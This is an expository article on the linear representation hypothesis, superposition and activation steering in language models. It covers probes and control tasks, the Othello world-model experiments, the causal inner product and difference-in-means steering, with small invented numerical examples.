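# The linear representation hypothesis and superposition as the theory behind activation steering

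## Activations, directions and the tests that find them

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without changing its prompt or trained weights. As the model runs, a researcher adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the numbers the model computes internally, called activations. This can make the output more truthful, for example, or make refusals less likely. The usual justification is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that properties of a text correspond to directions in the space of activations. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such methods, states that vector arithmetic on activations would not work effectively if models did not represent sentiment, gender or style in a roughly linear way. A related idea, superposition, holds that a model can fit many more of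 these directions into the space than the space has dimensions, with some overlap between them.

### Inside a transformer

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, these vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions in the text, and a small feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time. Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes a new vector and adds it on. With x for the vector at one token position as it enters a layer:

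x_mid = x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x_next = x_mid + (output of the feed-forward network)

This running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer, a linear map called the unembedding turns it into a score for every possible next token. Here, an activation means the residual stream vector at one layer for one token position. Later layers read only the sum, so they process a vector added by a researcher in the same way as one added by a layer.

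### A worked example in three dimensions

Real activations have hundreds or thousands of entries. Suppose instead that a model has activations with three, and that the feature of interest (a feature is any property of the input that activations may carry) is "this statement is true". Four invented statements produce these activations:

| Statement | Activation | Dot product with (2, 1, 2) | First entry |
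|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (3, 1, 1) | 9 | 3 |
| Rome is in Italy | (3, 3, 3) | 15 | 3 |
| Paris is in Italy | (1, 0, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| Rome is in France | (1, 2, 1) | 6 | 1 |

The activations for the true statements average (3, 2, 2), and those for the false ones average (1, 1, 0). Subtracting the second mean from the first gives the difference in means, v = (2, 1, 2), which has length √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. A direction is where a vector points, regardless of its length, so (4, 2, 4) has the same direction as v.

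The dot product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds the results. If the activation for "Paris is in France" is h = (3, 1, 1) and the direction is v = (2, 1, 2), then h·v = 6 + 1 + 2 = 9. This is how far h extends along v, multiplied by ‖v‖, the length of v. The projection of h onto v is the part of h that lies along v, (h·v / ‖v‖²) v, which here is (9/9)(2, 1, 2) = (2, 1, 2). Subtracting it from h leaves (1, 0, −1), whose dot product with v is zero.

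A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant, w·h + b, and classifies the statement by the sign of the result. Training adjusts w and b until the probe makes few mistakes on labelled examples. With w = (2, 1, 2) and b = −7.5, the probe classifies all four statements correctly, but its score also depends on the city. Moving from Paris to Rome adds (0, 2, 2) to the activation, which raises the score by 6. A probe with w = (1, 0, 0) and b = −2 also classifies all four correctly, and its score doesn't depend on the city. So the vector that a feature adds to the activation (the representation vector, here (2, 1, 2)) can differ from the vector used to detect the feature (the probe vector).

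Steering replaces the activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. This raises the dot product with v by α‖v‖². With α = 1, the activation of "Paris is in Italy" moves from (1, 0, −1) to (3, 1, 1), which is the activation of "Paris is in France", and its dot product with v rises from 0 to 9. This arithmetic doesn't involve the later layers, so it takes an experiment to find out whether the model then writes as if the statement were true.

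### From word arithmetic to a hypothesis

The idea that meaning might behave like this came from word vectors, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of context. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) used vectors from a recurrent network trained to predict words in broadcast news. To answer "a is to b as c is to what?", they computed b − a + c and chose the word whose vector was closest in direction to the result. The result for king minus man plus woman was very close to the vector for queen. On 8,000 grammatical questions such as "good is to better as rough is to what?", this method answered 39.6% correctly with the network's largest vectors and at most 16.5% with vectors from latent semantic analysis, an older technique. Guessing would get far less than 1% right.

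Those results made the method famous, but it did much worse on a broader test. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, wrote 99,200 questions spread evenly over 40 relations. GloVe, then the strongest set of word vectors on the standard test, scored 80.4% on that test and 28.5% on the new questions. More than half of the meaning questions in the standard test had concerned countries and their capitals, and capitals were unusually easy. A second model that Gladkova and colleagues tried got between 69% and 79% of capitals right, depending on its settings, but only 20% to 25% of male–female pairs, the relation between king and queen, and none of the pairs linking an animal to its shelter, such as fox and den. The procedure also bars the three words of the question from being the answer. Even so, a typical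 mistake was an inflected form of one of them, such as "potatoes" where the answer was "brown", which suggests that adding the offset often left the vector too close to the starting word.

The modern statement dates from 2022. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation linear if features correspond to directions in activation space. When several features are present with strengths x₁, x₂ and so on, the activation is

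x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

where each W is the representation vector of one feature. The four statements above fit this pattern, with (2, 1, 2) for truth and (0, 2, 2) for Rome, except that they also need a constant, (1, 0, −1), which the formula leaves out and which affine accounts put back. Elhage and colleagues stress that the features themselves are almost certainly non-linear functions of the input. Only the step from features to activation is linear.

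"Toy Models of Superposition" considers three definitions of a feature. The first, any function of the input, is too permissive because "cat plus car" would count. The second, any property that humans understand, is too narrow because a model may track chemistry that nobody has described yet. The third is any property for which a sufficiently large network would reliably set aside a neuron. The paper is written with the third definition in mind but doesn't commit to it, and it notes that whether a representation is linear depends on what one counts as the features.

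Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 2 new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. They found that these papers mean different things by it, and they adopt a distinction from a 2024 essay by Lewis Smith. In the strong form of the hypothesis, networks represent all the features they use as linear directions, while in the weak form they represent some features this way.

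A single counterexample refutes the strong form, and researchers have found several. In some models, for instance, days of the week lie on a circle. The weak form is much harder to test because it claims only that some features are linear, so its defender can reply that any nonlinear feature was never one of them. Evidence for one feature also doesn't generalize well. Finding a direction for grammatical gender in one model doesn't show that the same model has a direction for gender bias, or that another model has one for grammatical gender. Bartoszcze and colleagues judge the evidence for the weak form much stronger than that for the strong form, which seems right. But if only some features are directions, a researcher who wants to steer has to establish for each feature separately that there is a direction to push along.

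### Reading a feature and using it

The claim that a model represents truth linearly can mean that a linear probe can detect truth from the activations, or that later layers use that same information to produce the output. Lee and colleagues call these representation formation and representation use, and criticize the literature for conflating them. Steering requires representation use, because changing a property in a layer's activations has no effect if later layers don't use it, even when a probe can read it perfectly.

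Probes test only whether a model forms a representation, and even then a high score can mislead, because a flexible probe may learn the task by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) describes a way to check for this. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model, and then trained the same probes on a control task in which each word in the vocabulary was randomly assigned one of the 45 tags. A probe can get the random tags right only by memorising words. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, while a probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The gap between the two scores, which Hewitt and Liang call selectivity, is 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other. The hidden-layer probe's 0.1-point gain on the real task is therefore little evidence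 that it reads ELMo's representations better.

Checking selectivity can change the ranking of layers as well as probes. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because word identity is easier to recover from the first layer.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that such a control is an odd basis for comparison because it does not much resemble a language task. It forces "love" to be always a noun or always a verb, and a plain lookup table solves it best. For a feature of whole statements, such as truth, a researcher can instead shuffle the labels among the statements. The two sets of examples may still differ superficially, in length or vocabulary. *Excess Separability* (2026), on detecting whether test questions have leaked into training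 data, therefore calls for both a random-label task and the strongest possible classifier built from the surface differences alone. A failed linear probe shows only that the property is not linearly readable at that point in the network.

Testing whether a model uses the information a probe finds requires an intervention. One common test deletes the probe's direction from the activation by subtracting the projection, h − (h·ŵ)ŵ, where ŵ is the probe vector scaled to length one, and then measures how far the model's performance falls. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found that this test is flawed because deleting one direction can leave the same information elsewhere in the activation. In the example, deleting the direction of the probe (1, 0, 0) sets the first entry to zero, but a new probe can still read truth from the third entry minus the second, which is 0 for both true statements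 and −1 for both false ones.

Jiang trained small networks on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets nest, deleted the direction a linear probe had found, and then trained a fresh probe on the result. On the bracket task, a small transformer lost close to a third of its accuracy after the deletion, yet the fresh probe scored 1.000, the same as the original. So the size of the accuracy drop, whether large or near zero, does not show whether the model needs the information. Jiang instead proposes fitting and deleting probes until none beats chance, then removing the whole resulting subspace. In two pretrained models, this reduced relative accuracy by 0.71 and 0.89, while removing random subspaces of the same dimension reduced it by less than 0.03. The comparison is needed because deleting many directions at once is harmful in itself. Probes were also most accurate several blocks above the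 layer where deletion did the most damage, so probe accuracy may be a poor basis for choosing a steering layer. The tasks were narrow and the largest model had only about 410 million parameters, but the reason for refitting the probe applies to models of any size.

Adding a vector tests whether moving an activation along the direction is enough to change the output in the expected way. The natural control is a random vector of equal length. In the example, (−2, 2, 1) also has length 3, so it moves the activation for "Paris is in Italy" as far as v does, but it leaves that activation's dot product with v at 0. If vectors like this change the output as much as v does, the effect comes from the size of the disturbance and is unrelated to truth. Outperforming this control still does not prove that the model relies on the direction in ordinary operation. Jiang points to work by Makelov and colleagues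 in which an intervention changed the output as though a feature had changed, but acted through an otherwise dormant pathway.

### Othello: black and white, mine and yours

The best-known example of a conclusion that depended on which feature was tested comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it encloses. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer with 512-dimensional activations on 20 million random legal games. The model received only a list of moves, without the board or the rules, and had to predict a legal next move. Its error rate was 0.01%, down from 93.29% before training.

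Li and colleagues then probed the activations for the state of each square: black, white or empty. Linear probes never got below 20% error. As a control, they also probed a network with random weights, where linear probes had 27% to 29% error, so training the network had barely helped the linear probes. Probes with a hidden layer got as low as 1.7% error on the trained network, compared with about 25% on the random one. Li and colleagues concluded that if the model represented the board internally, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

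In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same trained network and changed only the labels. The new labels marked whether each disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

| Linear probe for | Accuracy at the lowest point | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Black / white / empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
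| Mine / yours / empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost identical figures, 90.8% rising to 99.5%, and explains that the new labels suit the game because the rules for a legal move depend on who owns each disc, not on its colour. If ownership is +1 for mine and −1 for yours, and turn is +1 on odd moves, when black plays, and −1 on even moves, then colour is ownership multiplied by turn, with black as +1 and white as −1. No weighted sum of ownership and turn can reproduce that product. A search for colour in a network that stores the two as separate directions will therefore correctly find that colour is represented non-linearly, even though ownership is linear.

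An intervention supported the new labels. Nanda and colleagues added the probe vector for "mine" or "yours" to the residual stream at a series of layers, x + αp, to flip one disc, then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 test positions, the average number of errors fell from 2.72 without intervention to 0.10. Li and colleagues' more elaborate procedure, which followed the gradient of a non-linear probe, reduced it to 0.12. A random vector would be unlikely to have this effect, since the predictions had to match the legal moves of one particular board. Late in the game, the model often had the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the full board, which suggests some other route to the answer. The same intervention still reduced errors on late positions from 1.99 to 0.11, so the model was using its representation of the board, though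 perhaps not exclusively.

Nanda and colleagues read the episode as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model, since black and white had seemed the obvious labels to a human. Two years later, Bartoszcze and colleagues still cited the Othello board as an example of a highly non-linear representation. But if researchers can always blame a failed probe on the wrong choice of feature, no failure need ever count against the hypothesis, which is the same problem the weak form has.

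### Four things a claim must name

Lee and colleagues define linear representation for specific cases instead of asking whether the hypothesis is true in general. They first fix a model M, a layer l, a feature f, a dataset D, an error measure and a tolerance ε. The feature is linearly represented there if, for some matrix W and constant b, the prediction Wh + b has an average error of at most ε over D. The model also uses the representation if a specified intervention on h changes the output as a real change in the feature would.

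Under this definition, with 5% errors allowed on held-out games, the Othello network trained on random games linearly represents ownership from layer 2 upward, where the probe reaches 97.2% accuracy, but does not linearly represent colour at any layer. Both claims are falsifiable, and they are consistent with each other. However, the definition lets the experimenter choose the tolerance and the intervention, and it requires neither a random-label probe nor a random vector of equal length as a control, so a careless study could still satisfy it.

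Lee and colleagues found that a substantial fraction of the papers invoking the linear representation hypothesis assume it without testing it, to justify probes, sparse autoencoders (networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned vectors) or steering vectors. The theorems such papers can cite, including those that replace the ordinary dot product with a "causal" inner product, apply to the last layer before the unembedding, whereas steering experiments tend to work best in the middle of the network. A theorem about king and queen at the last layer of one model therefore doesn't justify steering refusal at a middle layer of another.

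## What the linear hypothesis states, and why training might make it true

Most of the mathematics behind the linear representation hypothesis concerns the last activation before the unembedding, where the link between activation and output is simple enough to allow proofs.

### The next-token model

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, write λ(x) for the last activation that a model computes from a context x, and γ(y) for the vector that the unembedding holds for a token y. The probability of y as the next token is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)). Dividing by the total over the vocabulary makes the probabilities add up to one:

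P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′))

The denominator is the same for every token, so it disappears when one probability is divided by another:

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

The log-odds between two tokens therefore depend on the context only through the dot product of the context's representation with the difference between the tokens' unembedding vectors.

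This theory covers only features that Park and colleagues call concepts. A concept is a two-valued property of the next word, such as its gender or its language, that can vary while everything else about the word stays the same. A counterfactual pair is two tokens that differ only in the concept, such as "king" and "queen" for male/female. Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values exists. Gender and English/French are separable, as "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" show, but English/French and English/Russian are not, because no word can be both French and Russian.

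### Three statements of linearity

Researchers have used "linear representation" in at least three senses, and Park and colleagues give each a precise form for a concept W:

- Subspace: for every counterfactual pair, the second token's unembedding vector minus the first's is a positive multiple of one vector, γ_W.
- Measurement: for every counterfactual pair, the log-odds of the second token over the first equal α(λ·γ_W), where the positive number α may depend on the pair but not on the context.
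- Intervention: for some vector λ_W, adding cλ_W to the activation makes the concept more likely as c grows, and leaves the probabilities of all causally separable concepts unchanged.

The subspace statement implies the measurement statement. If γ(queen) − γ(king) = αγ_W, substituting this into the log-odds formula gives α(λ·γ_W), so γ_W is a probe vector that requires no training. If French text were disproportionately about men, a probe trained to detect gender could learn to rely on signs of French. γ_W avoids this problem because it comes only from pairs of words that differ in gender alone.

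The intervention statement needs a second vector. Park and colleagues define λ_W through pairs of contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". The second context must make the concept more likely and must not disturb any separable concept. If the differences between all such pairs of activations are positive multiples of one vector, that vector is λ_W. By the log-odds formula, it has to satisfy

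λ_W·γ_W > 0, and λ_W·γ_Z = 0 for every concept Z that is separable from W.

Nothing guarantees that the probe vector γ_W meets the second condition. An invented model with four tokens and two-dimensional activations shows what goes wrong when it doesn't:

| Token | Unembedding vector |
|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) |
| queen | (1, 0) |
| roi | (1, 1) |
| reine | (2, 1) |

Both gender pairs differ by (1, 0) and both language pairs differ by (1, 1), so the subspace statement holds for both concepts. But adding the gender probe vector (1, 0) to an activation raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 1 and those of "roi" over "king" by (1, 0)·(1, 1) = 1, so it pushes the model towards French as much as towards female words. Adding (1, −1) instead raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 1 and leaves those of "roi" over "king" unchanged. The corresponding steering vector for French is (0,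 1), which raises the log-odds of "roi" over "king" by 1 and leaves those of "queen" over "king" unchanged.

### The causal inner product

An inner product turns two vectors into a number and so defines lengths and angles. The most familiar is the dot product. Others have the form aᵀMb, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every non-zero vector a positive squared length. Park and colleagues call an inner product causal if γ_WᵀMγ_Z = 0 for every pair of causally separable concepts W and Z, so the vectors for separable concepts are orthogonal (at right angles) by definition.

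Such an inner product converts probe vectors into steering vectors. One candidate for λ_W is Mγ_W. Its dot product with γ_Z is γ_WᵀMγ_Z, which is zero, and its dot product with γ_W is a squared length, which is positive, so it satisfies both conditions. The theorem also assumes that there are d − 1 concepts separable from W, where d is the number of dimensions, and that their probe vectors together with γ_W span the whole space. Then only one direction satisfies both conditions, so Mγ_W must point along λ_W. A researcher can therefore average the differences between word pairs to get the probe vector, then multiply it by M to get the steering vector, without finding pairs of contexts that differ in exactly one respect.

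M still has to come from somewhere. Park and colleagues assume that in a token drawn at random from the vocabulary, separable concepts are statistically independent: learning that the token is French says almost nothing about its gender. The proof needs only the weaker condition that λ_W·γ and λ_Z·γ are uncorrelated, or

λ_Wᵀ Cov(γ) λ_Z = 0,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. Setting M = Cov(γ)⁻¹, and so λ_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W, turns this equation into γ_WᵀCov(γ)⁻¹γ_Z = 0, which is the definition of a causal inner product. The theorem further assumes that a causal inner product exists and that d mutually separable concepts have probe vectors spanning the space. Even then it leaves d positive numbers undetermined, one scale per concept, and Park and colleagues set them all to 1 because they have no principle for choosing.

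For the four tokens above, the covariance matrix has rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25), and its inverse has rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8). Multiplying the probe vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) by the inverse gives (4, −4) and (0, 4), which are the two steering vectors found earlier at four times the length. The result is exact because every combination of gender and language occurs once. If the vocabulary had a second masculine French noun at the same point as "roi", the estimate for gender would become a multiple of (6, −5), which raises "roi" over "king" by 1 for every 6 that it raises "queen" over "king". The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on how balanced the vocabulary is. The assumption of d spanning concepts is also a heavy idealisation for a real model. Park and colleagues examined 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, which has 4,096 dimensions.

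### Probe vectors and steering vectors as different objects

The ordinary dot product between two probe vectors depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates, because the same model can be written in many coordinate systems. We can replace every unembedding vector γ by Aγ + β, where A is any invertible matrix and β any constant vector, and every activation λ by A⁻ᵀλ, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of A. The matrices cancel in the dot product between activation and unembedding vector, and β adds the same amount to every token's score, so the probabilities stay the same. The training objective depends only on those probabilities, so it has the same value for both versions. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses this freedom to place contexts and tokens in one shared space.

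In the four-token model, choosing A with rows (1, −1) and (0, 1) changes the probe vectors for gender and French from (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45° apart, to (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are 90° apart. The steering vectors change from (1, −1) and (0, 1) to (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each now equals its probe vector. In general, the causal inner product is the ordinary dot product in a coordinate system where the two kinds of vector coincide.

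Under every such change, parallel difference vectors stay parallel, and the dot product of a probe vector with a steering vector keeps its value. The angle between two probe vectors can change, and so can the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle) between a probe vector and a steering vector. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, reports a related theorem from 2024: under specific conditions, such linear properties hold either in all models with the same output distribution or in none of them.

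*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) works out how steering and probe vectors transform when the coordinates of activations change at any layer. If each activation h becomes Bh + t, a steering vector v becomes Bv, because it is a difference between activations and the constant t cancels. A probe vector w must become B⁻ᵀw, or its readings would change. The paper proves that no rule except "always return zero" converts probe vectors into steering vectors consistently under every invertible B. An inner product supplies a conversion, but it is consistent only under changes that preserve lengths and angles, or angles alone if only the vector's direction matters. Software stores both kinds of vector as a list of d numbers, so it is easy to add a probe's weights to an activation without noticing that they need to be converted first.

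This is a reason to prefer the difference in means for steering. It is a difference between activations, so it transforms like a steering vector and can be computed without an inner product. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, cite earlier work on truthfulness in which steering with probe weights did significantly worse than steering with activation differences. That result fits the argument but doesn't confirm it, because the two kinds of vector also come from different estimation procedures.

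A researcher who has only a probe can still use it to steer. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) call adding a probe vector to an activation a "type mismatch" and propose dual steering instead. They take φ(λ), the average of all unembedding vectors weighted by the model's next-token probabilities, add the probe vector to it, and solve for the activation that produces the new average. Their theorem assumes that the probe gives the concept's true log-odds at every activation. Under that assumption, dual steering finds, among all activations with a chosen probe score, the one whose next-token distribution diverges least from the original, if such an activation exists. If the next-token distribution also factors into a part for the concept and a part for everything else, dual steering changes the second part as little as possible.

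For a small step, dual steering multiplies the probe vector by the inverse covariance of the unembedding vectors, with each token weighted by its current probability. The 2023 recipe has the same form but weights every token equally. The correction in dual steering changes with the context, so no fixed steering vector reproduces it. In Gemma-3-4B, Park, Nief and colleagues steered the context "Author gives an insight into what it costs US taxpayers to build and" towards third-person verbs. Adding the probe vector directly moved much of the probability to the irrelevant word "to" along the way. Dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates".

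### Why training might produce parallel differences

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation of why a trained model should satisfy the subspace statement, based on a simplified picture of language. Each next word expresses the values of m two-valued concepts, and each combination of values has its own token. A context settles some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but leaves gender open. Two contexts that settle the same concepts in the same way give the same probabilities for the next word. Giving each combination its own token is a drastic simplification, because 15 concepts already have 32,768 combinations, more than the 32,000 tokens in LLaMA-2's vocabulary.

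Their first result assumes matched log-odds. Suppose masculine words are twice as common as feminine ones overall. The condition then requires that in every context that leaves gender open, the trained model makes "king" exactly twice as likely as "queen", "actor" exactly twice as likely as "actress", and so on. By the log-odds formula,

λ·(γ(king) − γ(queen)) = λ·(γ(actor) − γ(actress)) = log 2

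for every such context. The two difference vectors have the same dot product with all of these activations, so their projections onto the space that the activations span must be identical, and therefore parallel. The theorem doesn't constrain the parts of the vectors outside that space.

Matched log-odds hold when all the concepts are independent in the training data and the model has learned the probabilities correctly. Concepts in real text are routinely dependent, since feminine words are more likely with some occupations and topics than with others. For dependent concepts, Jiang and colleagues prove the weaker result that the difference vectors lie in a low-dimensional subspace, though not necessarily on one line.

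Their main contribution is an argument that doesn't need matched log-odds and applies to contexts that settle the concept. When a context makes clear that the next word is feminine, the probability of "king" relative to "queen" should approach zero, so λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)) has to keep growing. When a context makes clear that the word is masculine, the same dot product has to keep falling. Both requirements also apply to γ(actress) − γ(actor), with the same two activations. In effect, training fits each difference vector to separate two examples, one feminine and one masculine. Earlier work had shown that for this kind of problem, gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers in whichever direction lowers the error fastest, converges to the direction that separates the examples by the widest margin. Because the examples are the same for every word pair, all the difference vectors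 end up pointing the same way.

The theorem's assumptions are much narrower than its conclusion might suggest. It covers a fragment of training with only two contexts, each of which determines the value of this one concept and nothing else. The activations for the two contexts are distinct and fixed, the loss is exponential, the step size is suitable, and the alignment becomes complete only in the limit of endless training. A companion theorem lets the activations learn too, but also assumes that the difference vectors and the two activations start out mutually orthogonal and equal in length, which is roughly true of random vectors in high dimensions. The difference between the two activations then also becomes parallel to the difference vectors, so the steering vector and the probe vector converge to the same direction under the ordinary dot product. The training objective does not determine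 the coordinate system, but gradient descent from a typical starting point may lead to one in which ordinary angles have some meaning.

Simulations suggest that the effect extends beyond the fragment. Jiang and colleagues generated random networks of three to seven concepts with random probabilities, so matched log-odds were not guaranteed, and trained models with as many dimensions as concepts. The average cosine similarity between difference vectors for the same concept was at least 0.97 among unembedding vectors, among activations, and between the two. Linear structure also appeared with Adam, a more elaborate optimiser, and a reasonable amount remained when models had fewer dimensions than concepts. In LLaMA-2, they took activations for the same sentences in two languages and compared them with differences between translated words. Matching concepts aligned better than unrelated ones,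 but the similarities were well below those in the simulations. The theory therefore describes a pressure towards linearity in real models but does not predict how strong it will be for any particular feature.

### Relations that appear often in the training data

How often a fact appears in the training data also seems to matter. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo and colleagues (2025) studied factual relations such as the one between a country and its capital. They tested whether a single affine map, Wh + b, could turn the middle-layer activation for the subject (France) into the final activation for the object (Paris) for all the pairs in a relation. For two OLMo models, with about 1 and 7 billion parameters, they reconstructed the training batches and counted how often the subject and object had appeared together by a given stage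 of training. For GPT-J, an older model, they used estimated counts.

A relation's average co-occurrence count correlated strongly with whether a good affine map existed. Once the count passed a threshold, a good map was very likely, even early in training. This is compatible with the gradient-descent argument, in which alignment builds up over many updates. However, Jiang and colleagues' theorems contain no threshold and concern a different layer.

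Models can still learn rare relations. Lee and colleagues note that models can learn company–CEO pairs well without representing them through an affine map, so learning a relation doesn't in general make its representation linear. They also caution that the link between linearity and frequency is so far only a correlation. Even a relation with a good affine map may have no single steering vector, because adding one fixed vector is the special case where W leaves its input unchanged, while a general W moves different subjects by different amounts.

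### Orthogonality as evidence

Park and colleagues tested their 2023 theory on the unembedding vectors of LLaMA-2 7B. They used 27 concepts, most of them from the analogy questions of Gladkova and colleagues, with 4 to 63 word pairs each. For each pair, they averaged the vector differences of the concept's other pairs and measured how far the omitted pair's difference extended along that average. Word pairs aligned with their concept's direction far better than 100,000 random pairs for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part (such as "bus" and "seats").

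The steering test used contexts such as "Long live the", where "king" was the most likely next word. Adding increasing multiples of Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W for male/female made "queen" the most likely word and eventually drove "king" out of the top five. It barely changed the log-odds of "King" over "king". For "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the top word became "woman" instead of "queen", but "woman" still fits the concept.

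Park and colleagues also reported that separable concepts were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product, but this evidence is much weaker than it looks. The cosine of the angle between two random vectors in d dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. In LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions that is 1/64, or about 0.016, so unrelated vectors are nearly orthogonal whether or not they mean anything. Multiplying by the inverse covariance brings them even closer to orthogonal, because it amounts to whitening, a transformation that spreads the unembedding vectors out as evenly as possible. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make every token's vector exactly orthogonal to every other.

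Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. They tested a follow-up paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025), which uses the same inner product for concepts such as "mammal" and "animal". They ran its published code on invented categories, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin", "jelly" and "cactus", and found the same orthogonality. They found it again after replacing the trained unembedding vectors with random ones. Words for joy also came out roughly orthogonal to sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. If joy and sadness look unrelated under this geometry, the geometry can't support steering from one to the other by reversing a vector's sign.

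In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, models with enough dimensions learned nearly orthogonal directions even for concepts that depended on each other. Orthogonality therefore doesn't indicate independence, even when it arises through training. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), a study of how concepts interact across languages, still treats near-zero values of the causal inner product as a sign of approximate separability. That interpretation needs a baseline from random word pairs or random unembedding vectors.

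The remaining evidence is harder to explain by chance. Park and colleagues found clusters of related concepts that were not orthogonal, notably among verb forms and among language pairs. Some of this comes from shared words. "Accept" is the starting word for both "accepts" and "accepted", and even if the three vectors were random, orthogonal and equal in length, the two differences would have a cosine similarity of 0.5. But if the vectors were random, "queen" minus "king" wouldn't line up with the average difference for the other pairs, and adding a random vector wouldn't reliably turn "king" into "queen". Adding a random vector would usually leave the log-odds of "King" over "king" nearly unchanged, though, so the steering result is stronger evidence that the vector affects its target concept than that it leaves other concepts unchanged.

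### From the last layer to the middle

The formula for P(y | x) describes only the last activation, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that they don't address intermediate layers. A vector added at an intermediate layer passes through attention heads and feed-forward networks before it reaches the unembedding, and the same vector can change their outputs differently in different contexts. Intermediate layers also have no fixed set of token vectors to take the place of γ(y), so the subspace statement has no direct counterpart there.

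The theory predicts linearity in the last layer, but the clearest experimental evidence for it comes from the middle layers. In the studies that Lee and colleagues surveyed, probing and steering for sentiment worked best at middle layers and weakened towards the end, and both also worked best in the middle for political perspective. In one 28-layer model, probing and steering for six features, including truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy, worked best at layer 15. The surveyed cases of non-linear representation came most often from the last layer. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem. Existing work offers reasons why middle layers carry more useful information in general, but not why that information should be more linear.

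The softmax argument may partly extend to attention heads. Park, Nief and colleagues observe that attention also uses a softmax of dot products, in this case between vectors called queries and keys that each head computes from the activations. But Yao and colleagues show that there is especially wide freedom to change coordinates there. In standard dot-product attention, any invertible change to the queries has a matching change to the keys that leaves the model's output the same, so the angle between two queries depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. This change doesn't affect the residual stream, so their argument doesn't rule out meaningful angles there.

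Parallel differences, accurate probes and effective steering vectors occur together at the last layer because of the softmax formula, but at a middle layer a researcher has to establish each one separately.

### Features without word pairs

Another reason the features that matter most for steering tend to fall outside the theory is that they don't correspond to counterfactual pairs of tokens. "The earth is flat" is untrue, but no single token makes it so, and no pair of tokens differs in truthfulness the way "king" and "queen" differ in gender. Nguyen and Leng point out that even the word pairs are ambiguous, since "king" and "queen" also differ in their first letter and are different playing cards.

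Their extension replaces token pairs with pairs of prompts. For each pair, one prompt with the property and one without, they subtract the activations at a chosen layer to get a difference λ̃ᵢ. They then assume that, after a transformation Ψ and scaling to length one, these differences scatter around one true direction according to a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the analogue of a bell curve for directions. The density at a unit vector u is proportional to exp(κμ·u), where μ is the central direction and κ measures how tightly the differences cluster around it. The maximum-likelihood estimate of μ, the value that makes the observed differences most probable, is simply the sum of the unit vectors scaled to length one. Translated back into activation space, the steering vector points along

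Σ λ̃ᵢ / ‖Ψλ̃ᵢ‖

Nguyen and Leng call this the Sum of Activation-based Normalized Differences, or SAND. When Ψ is the identity, SAND is the difference in means, except that every pair gets equal weight. If two pairs gave the differences (4, 0) and (0, 1), the difference in means would point along (4, 1) and SAND along (1, 1). Their other choice for Ψ is Cov(γ)^½, which carries the geometry of the causal inner product over from the unembedding. They report that SAND outperforms existing methods at both monitoring and steering LLaMA models.

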